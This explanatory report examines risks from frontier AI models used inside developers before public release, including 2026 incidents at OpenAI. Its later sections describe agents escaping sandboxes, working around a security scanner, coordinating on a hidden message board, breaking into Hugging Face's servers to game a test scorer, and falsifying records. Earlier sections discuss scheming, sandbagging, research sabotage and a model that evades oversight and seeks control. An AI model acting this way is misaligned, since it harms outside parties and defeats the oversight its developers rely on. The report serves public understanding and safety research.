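# Risks from frontier AI models used inside companies, out of sight of the public and governments

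## What is internal deployment, and why do companies use their best models in-house first?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies build them. The main ones are OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), and Elon Musk's xAI, recently renamed SpaceXAI (Grok). The public can use a model once its developer puts it into a product or sells access to it. By then, the developer's staff have often been using it for weeks or months, and some models are never released.

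This in-house use is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. The paper comes from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It covers only the most capable general-purpose systems, because small specialised tools seldom pose severe risks. "System" here means the model together with the prompts, databases and tools around it, because the same model can do far more in some set-ups than in others.

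*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same definition. It distinguishes internal deployment from external deployment, which gives the system to customers or the public, and from development, which means building a tool that does not yet do any work. An internally deployed system does work that benefits the company, but nobody outside the company can use it.

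Public evidence on how long companies use models internally before releasing them is patchy. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release, according to Stix and colleagues. They also cite an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released.

### From training to public release

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Training starts with huge amounts of text and later uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. In this later phase the model already takes actions, which may include writing and running code or using other tools inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from surrounding systems. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at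 a given moment.

Evaluation means testing a checkpoint to learn what the model can do and how it behaves. It can begin before training finishes. Before GPT-4o launched in 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour) worked for several months with snapshots from different points in training, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

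Developers run many of these tests themselves, but several outside bodies take part or keep watch:

- The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, are government bodies that test frontier models.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It tests single models and, as METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out, it also means to assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its systems.
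- Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are independent evaluators too. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with these three and METR to assess its models from inside the company, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts.

Internal use for real work comes next. Engineers have the model write code that the company will run, and researchers have it design experiments whose results they will rely on. The developer may then grant trusted-partner access, which means early or exclusive use by organisations that the developer or a government has vetted. This already counts as external deployment, even though the public still cannot see the model. Public release comes last and may also happen in stages. In a submission to a US government inquiry, OpenAI (2024) traces its own staged releases back to GPT-2 in 2019.

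Training, evaluation and internal use are different settings, although all three can take place inside the company and involve the same weights. In training, the company uses the results of the model's attempts to update the model's weights. In evaluation, it uses the output as evidence about the model and doesn't build on it. In internal use, the output goes into things the company depends on, such as its software, its research findings or the data for its next model. The model's access also differs. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Once a model is deployed internally, staff can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the same document.

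Definitions of internal deployment vary. OpenAI distinguishes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and counts training and testing as research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which proposes a compulsory waiting period, has a stricter definition. It defines internal use as any use of a checkpoint other than safety testing or further training of that checkpoint. An auditor could apply this definition, at least in principle.

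News coverage tends not to distinguish internal deployment from evaluation and training. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* treats the episode as a case of internal deployment, but it happened during an evaluation. On 20 September, another OpenAI model got around network restrictions and reached the internet during training. A rule that covered only internal use in the narrow sense would not have applied to either incident.

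Company-wide use can also begin very soon after training ends. The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data and staff. METR describes three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's chart dates internal models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, and Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, reads the chart as showing late September for Model 4. If both dates are right, hardly any time passed between the end of Model 4's training and its use across the company.

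Brinton also roughly estimated the gap between the best internal and the best public model from late February to late September 2026. It averaged about five points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. This is one blogger's reading of a chart, but it suggests that Anthropic's staff had a better model than the public did for most of those seven months.

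### How an internal model differs from the released one

Two versions of a model can share most of their training and still pose quite different risks. Kwon and Casper compare them along several lines, of which four matter most here:

| | Released version | Internal version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage limits | Fewer safeguards; sometimes a model that complies with any request |
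| Permissions | Limited, logged access through a fixed interface | Staff may change the model's instructions and tools; the model may write code and start training runs |
| Tasks | Work for customers, at a distance from the developer's own data | AI research, analysis of user behaviour, business strategy |
| Changes over time | Distinct versions that stay stable for customers | Continuous adjustment with no natural point for a fresh check |

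Safeguards differ most between public models and internal "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Companies have good reason to keep helpful-only models, because testers can't measure a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question on the subject. But Stix and colleagues point out that if a company builds an internal tool on a helpful-only model, everyone who uses the tool gains abilities that are unavailable in the public version.

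Stix and colleagues expect companies to face pressure to weaken safeguards on models used in-house. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a company has no customers to reassure about a model it does not sell. They admitted in April 2025 that this was conjecture, because companies had published so little. OpenAI has since described part of its practice, saying that it monitors its models in all internal deployments that use tools, so by its own account those models do not run without protection.

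Stix and colleagues distinguish three kinds of permission. Access permission lets a model read material such as the company's code, its research and perhaps the design of its security and oversight. Write permission lets it create new resources, such as code for training its successor. Execute permission lets it put its output into effect, for instance by adding code to the company's software without waiting for an engineer. A customer's chatbot normally has none of these permissions inside the developer's systems. An internal research agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools) may need all three, because it has to read earlier results, write an experiment and run it. Each added permission makes the agent more useful but also makes its actions harder to oversee.

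Staff may also have unusual control over the model. Some can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an employee could use this power to tell the model to always act in the employee's own interest. How much this matters depends on who has access, which may be the whole company, chosen teams or a few executives. Other AI systems may also use the model without a person involved. Narrow access means fewer people could misuse the model, but also that fewer would notice if someone did.

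The tasks range from answering an employee's questions, to doing part of a project, to working as a virtual colleague that makes its own decisions. AI companies have moved quickly towards the more independent uses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude began to run code at the company in 2025, instead of only suggesting it, and to work alone for longer stretches in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Transformer reports that Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

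### Why companies keep their best models inside

Safety testing is the least controversial reason to use a model in-house first. A company that finds a fault before release can fix it before outsiders exploit it. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

People inside the companies are now discussing whether to hold some models back permanently, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios that drew on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that the discussions include keeping future frontier models for internal use only. A compromise would be to offer the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop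 training new models'*. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that if a company does not trust a model with the public, it should trust it even less to build its successor. The argument is strong if the worry is how the model itself behaves, because it will not behave better just because its user is an employee. It is weaker if the worry is malicious users, because a company knows its few thousand staff but not its millions of customers. Safety concerns can therefore justify delaying a release without justifying unrestricted in-house use in the meantime.

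The role of cost is less clear. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and costs a few cents to answer a question. With costs like these, which are for an older model, a company has reason to sell to as many people as possible. But computing power is scarce, and chips can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time. The evidence that this affects release decisions is indirect. Transformer reports that over six months OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, believes that companies run their own AI with vastly more computing power behind it, but this is a loose remark, not a measurement.

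A public release also takes a lot of work, which takes people away from the next model. Patel lists misuse filters, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud providers, legal and press work, and extra training for things that customers want and AI researchers do not, such as designing slides.

Secrecy is another reason to use the best models in-house first. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" race in which the first company to reach human-level AI might gain a lead that nobody could close. A company in such a race has reason to keep rivals from using its best system, and even from knowing how good it is. Anthropic showed how seriously a developer can take concealing such knowledge when it removed much of the evidence from the published version of the METR assessment. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating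 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the material was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He was defending the removal of details about research methods, which doesn't establish that Anthropic withholds models for the same reasons, though the commercial logic would be much the same.

Companies use their best models in their own research, and this motive for in-house use is likely to grow the most. AI researchers are the scarcest workers at an AI company. Stix and colleagues reason that a company that could expand from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions might soon find selling access to its models a minor business. No company is near that figure, but METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it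 attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that number comes from informal polls and interviews and is much less reliable.

Faster research widens the gap between the models staff use and those the public can use, even if release delays stay the same, because, as Patel notes, models improve more in the same few months. He also expects the delays to grow. So far, companies have kept releasing models because they want the revenue. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, while its staff were already using stronger models. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has forgone such revenue from the start. It says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. If it keeps to that plan, every model it builds along the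 way will stay in-house.

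## What can go wrong before a model is released?

Companies and outside evaluators have timed most of their safety tests for release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, and includes METR's own past work in the criticism. The usual approach comes from ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test cars, and toymakers check for choking hazards. Customers are the people most at risk from these products, so testing shortly before sale is early enough.

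A powerful model can harm people who never use it, even while its developer only stores it or uses it in-house. METR compares this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers must take strong security measures long before anyone puts the results to use. It adds that a developer who works in secret exposes the public to these risks without their knowledge or consent. Testing before release suits AI if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or very wide use. METR accepts that some of it does, and considers such testing necessary.

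Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that AI is like a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground. Transformer contrasts this with General Motors letting its staff race souped-up trucks around a closed arena, where the staff might get hurt but the neighbours would not.

METR describes three things that could go wrong before a model is released: someone could steal it, someone inside the company could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended.

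### Theft

A trained model is a set of files. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's filters, usage limits or logs. A thief may also take what METR calls algorithmic secrets, the know-how for training such a model, and use them to build their own. Stix and colleagues list foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves. They add that an intruder could secretly run jobs on the company's own computers without taking the model.

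Testing a model before release does little to prevent theft, because the tests measure the model's abilities and behaviour, not the security of the servers that hold it. METR points out that the risks from using a model stop when the company stops using it. But the risk of theft remains for as long as the company keeps the weights. The company therefore creates this risk when it decides to train the model, long before it thinks about release.

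The likelihood of theft depends on the company's security, which outsiders can seldom judge. METR concedes that keeping a model secret gives some protection because it makes the model a less obvious target. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) took a leak involving Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos model as a sign that the company's security was not good enough for dangerous capabilities. The article is commentary, not an audit, but it suggests that even a company that takes security seriously may fall short.

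### Misuse by insiders

Employees may misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. In the simplest case, someone asks an internal helpful-only model for something the public version would refuse. Transformer describes more serious hypothetical cases, in which an insider gets a well-behaved model to hand over its own weights to a foreign government, or removes its safety filters and has it run a large cyberattack. If the company tests the model only after months of internal use, the tests come too late to prevent misuse during those months.

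METR also raises the political objection that society probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI, even if no employee breaks a rule.

An insider could also do damage that firing them would not undo. Stix and colleagues describe a rogue employee who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the employee can exploit later, by making small changes to the data for training the next model or to the measures for judging it. If that model then helps to build its successor, the backdoor may survive into the next generation, leaving the company with a series of models that the employee can exploit.

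A milder form of interference has already come to light in a public product. According to Stix and colleagues, reports in early 2025 showed that Grok 3's system prompt had at one point told the model to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. Grok's millions of users had a chance to notice that its answers were off, whereas far fewer people see the answers of an internal tool.

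Some problems can arise without bad intent. Stix and colleagues note that some companies may let staff fine-tune models, which means training them a little further for a particular purpose. The resulting variants are hard to track, and another employee may build on one without checking it first.

### Agents with goals that nobody intended

Misalignment means that an AI system's goals, and therefore its behaviour, differ from what its developers intended. Stix and colleagues describe two main ways this could happen. Developers may reward the wrong thing by mistake, as when a model gets credit for passing software tests and learns to tamper with the tests. Or a model may behave well throughout training but differently in real work, because it encounters situations that training did not include. More speculatively, a model may learn to behave well only because this pleases its human raters.

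Agents with long and difficult tasks may also cause trouble for a more general reason. A mountain climber needs food, information and time to reach the summit, even though they aren't the goal. Similarly, an AI system with almost any ambitious task will do better at it if it has more computing power and isn't switched off halfway, so it may try to gain computing power and avoid being switched off. Researchers call this the instrumental convergence hypothesis. The system doesn't have to be malicious or feel anything about being switched off. This is still a hypothesis, and how strongly it applies depends on how a developer trains the system.

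Researchers use the term "scheming" for an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. A scheming model might, for instance, deliberately do badly in a test of its knowledge of chemical weapons so that the company sees no need for extra safeguards. Stix and colleagues reported in April 2025 that researchers had seen clumsy forms of scheming in controlled experiments. The 2026 incidents described in the next section moved the discussion of misbehaving agents beyond such experiments.

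According to METR, a misaligned agent used inside a company could, among other things, sabotage AI research, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. Some of this could happen during training, before anyone has tested the finished model for safety.

A model that runs experiments could sabotage research in small ways, such as fudging a few numbers, leaving out awkward results or steering researchers towards dead ends. According to Transformer, this is more likely to come from a model trying too hard to follow orders than from malice. If an agent can only finish its task by staying in operation, reducing oversight becomes part of the task. Small acts of sabotage are very hard to catch in research because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

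### How errors could pass from one model to the next

Apollo Research's first scenario, which Stix and colleagues call loss of control via automated AI R&D, begins with a company using its best model to help build a better one. The company then uses the better model to help build the next. Each model improves the process that produces its successor, so the process speeds up.

Stix and colleagues roughly estimate how much AI help could speed up a company's progress. They assume that the efficiency of its algorithms normally triples every year, so that a year from now the company can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. If AI help made efficiency grow ninefold a year instead, it would triple in half a year. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but because the gains compound, the company would make two years of normal progress in one, which is a doubling.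 The calculation is hypothetical and covers only algorithms, not the supply of chips or data.

Faster AI development leaves less time to test each model for safety. A company has a strong incentive to use a better model for research as soon as it has one. If new models arrive twice as often, its staff have half as long to examine each one before the next replaces it. Faster work by AI also produces more material for them to check in that time.

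The scenario turns dangerous if one of these models is misaligned. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model does well at first, cutting the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it harder work, more resources and more freedom. Then it runs into obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal questions, and people who want to change its instructions. Whenever it quietly works around one of them, its research results improve, and the company's training process rewards the behaviour that led to those results. After enough rounds, the model has a fixed habit of getting more resources and avoiding oversight, whatever the task. It might go on to hide copies of itself, alter the systems that monitor it, or shape its successors to share its goals. At the extreme, it could gain control of the company.

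This is a long chain of steps, and some are more plausible than others. The early ones require no unusual assumptions. Training rewards results, so if a model gets better results by breaking a rule and nobody notices, training will reward rule-breaking. It is much more speculative to claim that this would lead to a lasting drive for power, or that nobody at the company would notice for so long.

Errors can pass from one generation of models to the next even if no model seeks power. A model may write the code for its successor's training run, choose or generate the training data, grade the successor's answers, or run the experiments that researchers use to decide how to build it. A mistake in any of these tasks ends up in the successor's weights, where nobody can find it by reading them. The successor then does the same jobs for the next model, and by that time withdrawing the model that made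 the original mistake no longer helps.

An ordinary bug could spread this way too. If the program that grades answers accepts confident nonsense, the next model will learn to produce it and may then grade others. Fresh tests, independent data and a researcher who repeats an experiment by hand can all stop such errors from accumulating. These checks are weakest where a company uses one model to check another from the same family, since both may miss the same errors. This is a concern because, as Transformer notes, internal models increasingly help to monitor the development of their successors as well as to shape it.

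### Power that builds up in one company

In Apollo Research's second scenario, the problem is the people in charge of the models. The models do just what these people want, so the scenario does not require a misaligned model.

If a company speeds up its research mainly through better software, it doesn't need a sudden burst of new data centres, so outsiders who count chips and power stations would see nothing unusual. Meanwhile, a workforce of AI systems that never tires could let the company outcompete ordinary businesses in almost any market it entered. According to Stix and colleagues, the usual checks on corporate power would struggle, because regulators work too slowly and trade unions have little leverage over a firm that hardly needs workers.

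Political power could follow without anyone planning it. A government that relies on the company's models for intelligence analysis or cyber operations may become unable to do without them. Stix and colleagues also consider a deliberate seizure of power. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. An executive with a few trusted researchers and unrestricted access to the next model might need almost no one else. They could give military AI systems hidden loyalties, hack automated weapons or develop new ones in secret. Stix and colleagues think this could start innocently, with a small group that gradually uses its access more for its own purposes.

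For the coup scenario to happen, the models would have to beat top human experts at several strategic tasks, including political persuasion, cyber operations and military command. Soldiers, courts and rival companies would also have to react too slowly to stop it. No one has shown that such a coup is likely, but the scenario deserves attention because of what is at stake.

The claim that a company's progress could speed up without outsiders noticing has better support. METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and was confident that the company's faster progress did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, The Indian Express reports. An observer who tracked only that growth would therefore have missed the speed-up. thezvi adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one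 jump with Mythos. The speed-up was partly public, though. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times the earlier pace in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included unreleased models.

### How much AI research do models already do?

Both of Apollo Research's scenarios depend on models that do a large part of AI research. The companies have published several figures on how much of this research models do, but each figure uses its own definition and all are self-reported.

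Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared software as of May 2026, according to oracore.dev's *Anthropic's own data says AI is already building AI*. The figure does not measure who decided what to build.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how Anthropic's other headline figure, the eightfold rise in merged code per day, translates into research output. The increase in research must be less than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old and applied several standard economic models. Every model gave a more than twofold increase in a researcher's total output from coding agents alone. He stresses that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Anthropic itself has also cast doubt on the assumption about quality.

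Anthropic also gave a more direct measure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to classify the work, so the figure depends on classifications made by the systems it describes.

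OpenAI has reported what its AI can do rather than what share of the work it does. In *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's next goal is to build an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. These measures can't be converted into one another, so they don't show which company has automated more of its research.

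The most direct counter-evidence also comes from Anthropic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, says that the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. If this is right, the loop in Apollo Research's first scenario had not yet reached even the speed of the rough calculation.

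External testing, which Anthropic says agreed with this conclusion, gives it only limited support. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, with access for ten business days. It used five tasks, one of them a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR says that its work was not meant to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not assess the model's alignment.

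METR's much deeper investigation followed six weeks later, with an estimate that the pace was 1.9 times the old one. This may not contradict the system card. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae. Applied to the central estimate, that means AI alone would raise the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one, which is still short of double. METR's data also ran to late October and covered models more capable than Opus 5.5. However, METR thinks the true overall figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and much of that range is well above the system card's line. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company appears to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi.

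The estimate is uncertain. It relies on tasks whose results are easy to check, which may overstate what AI systems can do, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed on some points. Outsiders also can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR found that staff still use the models mostly as assistants. In a post carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The evidence therefore supports a large speed-up with people still in charge of the research, but doesn't show that AI can keep improving itself without them.

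Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from misalignment. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it assessed the overall alignment risk as "very low". In September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for Opus 5.5.

### Are internal users easier to control?

The main objection is that a company's own staff are much safer users than the public, because they are few and the company knows them. The company can also record what they do with a model and shut off an account or the whole model within minutes. On this view, a model that stays in-house is about as safe as a powerful model can be.

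Employees who ask an internal model for dangerous help must do so under their own names, on a system their employer monitors, so they take a much bigger risk than anonymous customers. This is a strong deterrent for ordinary employees, but a weaker one for those who run the monitoring or can overrule it. It also fails to protect the company if an employee has tampered with a training run, because the company can close the employee's account and still have the backdoor in its next model.

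The objection only partly applies to misbehaving agents. A company with few human users may still have many agents, since one researcher may start hundreds of them. Monitoring and an off switch help if somebody notices the problem while the agent is still running on the company's machines. But an off switch can't stop a copy that has already left those machines, or fix flawed work that the company has already built into a successor. Subtle sabotage is the hardest case, because a company that hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to turn the agent off. Anthropic argued in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the chance of such a model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". The report leaves out cases where people intend the harm, so it doesn't provide evidence about the risk from insiders.

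Limiting who can use a model protects less against theft, because the thief is not one of the users. It does help by leaving fewer people to bribe or deceive. But the weights are just as valuable to a foreign intelligence service however few people can use the model, and the files could still be stolen even if the company revoked every user's access.

In Apollo Research's scenario for the concentration of power, the danger comes from the small group of known users that the objection presents as a safeguard. If the people with access also decide what to monitor and when to switch the model off, the public is no safer even if the company controls its users perfectly.

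## What did the incidents of 2026 show?

In each of the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed between July and October 2026, an agent with an ordinary task did something nobody had asked it to do, often because it couldn't finish the task by permitted means. None of the cases involved thieves or rogue employees. Most happened while a company was testing a model, not while staff were using one for their work.

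### A model that published its own results

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 20 July. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Staff used the model in-house on a limited scale, under monitoring.

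One internal test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a way to cut the number of steps. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest rules, which ask entrants to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and published the results.

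OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the idea, and six later record entries credit it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. A competitor's model had thus used a research finding from an unreleased OpenAI model. The finding was harmless, but OpenAI had not decided to publish it, and nobody could take it back.

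On another occasion, the model found that other systems had solved its problem and tried to obtain their private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner. It described the workaround both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

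OpenAI paused internal use of the model, added safeguards and then restored limited access. It tested the new monitoring by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. That category is fairly broad and includes a failed attempt, for no good reason, to get into other employees' machines.

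OpenAI presents these problems as a lesson from internal deployment, although the GitHub posting happened during an evaluation. The company discovered the problems itself but gives no dates. Transformer puts the posting at least ten weeks before the disclosure, on or before 11 May. If that is right, OpenAI celebrated the model's mathematics after the model had broken out of its sandbox, and did not mention the breakout.

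### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

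Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, though here it ran without its usual filters. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used it. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model". A week later the company corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A safety check that a company carries out before release would therefore never have applied to this model.

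The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant only to supply them with software packages. By 26 May, some agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

OpenAI then had several chances to act:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
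- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down. Investigators found the next day that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it knew of, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

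The agents had a new message board and access to the internet by 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. But its own responders had identified the board eight days before the alert of 5 July, and the company failed to get that information to the people who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

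The break-in happened during an evaluation, but training had probably helped to cause it. The research model was trained during the weeks when agents could reach the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its systems and serious cases of forbidden communication between agents had become more frequent over a training run that contributed to the model. Training had also reinforced some of the probing. A rule that covered only evaluations would have applied too late to prevent what happened in training.

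OpenAI's agents had already been active on Hugging Face before the July break-in. On 13 May, an agent in training used a Hugging Face user's login token, left exposed on the internet, to look for a file. On 26 May, agents in another research run used similar tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the events of 26 May were connected with the break-in. It disclosed both episodes only on 26 August.

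### How the two companies worked out what had happened

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had picked up the attack earlier that week. The company could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model the agents ran on. It informed the police and hired outside forensic specialists.

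Hugging Face's staff wanted to use commercial frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The attacking agents had been running without such filters. Hugging Face had to do the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download.

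On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's internal network. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster there. Some of them ran on another model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

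While investigating that alert on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these logins after the attack, and that its own investigation had also turned up an account the agents used to store files. So it took evidence from both companies to establish whose agents they were. OpenAI said publicly that its security team discovered the activity internally, but the alert that prompted its response concerned the attack on its own systems. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before.

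### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 complete transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

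About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, because the test contained mistakes that its makers had not noticed. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, which show that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

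Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret text that each task asked them to find, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read about the test online and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so they set out to deceive or alter the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents expected, so they gained nothing from the campaign.

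OpenAI had first said that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. Looking up answers is a familiar way to cheat, and testers can guard against it by taking the answers offline. The later explanation is more troubling for anyone who relies on tests, because it involves hundreds of agents dividing up the work of finding a cheat that would help all of them. Some even took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications were small, but these records are a company's main evidence when it investigates an incident.

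Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then added that it would still serve the goal.

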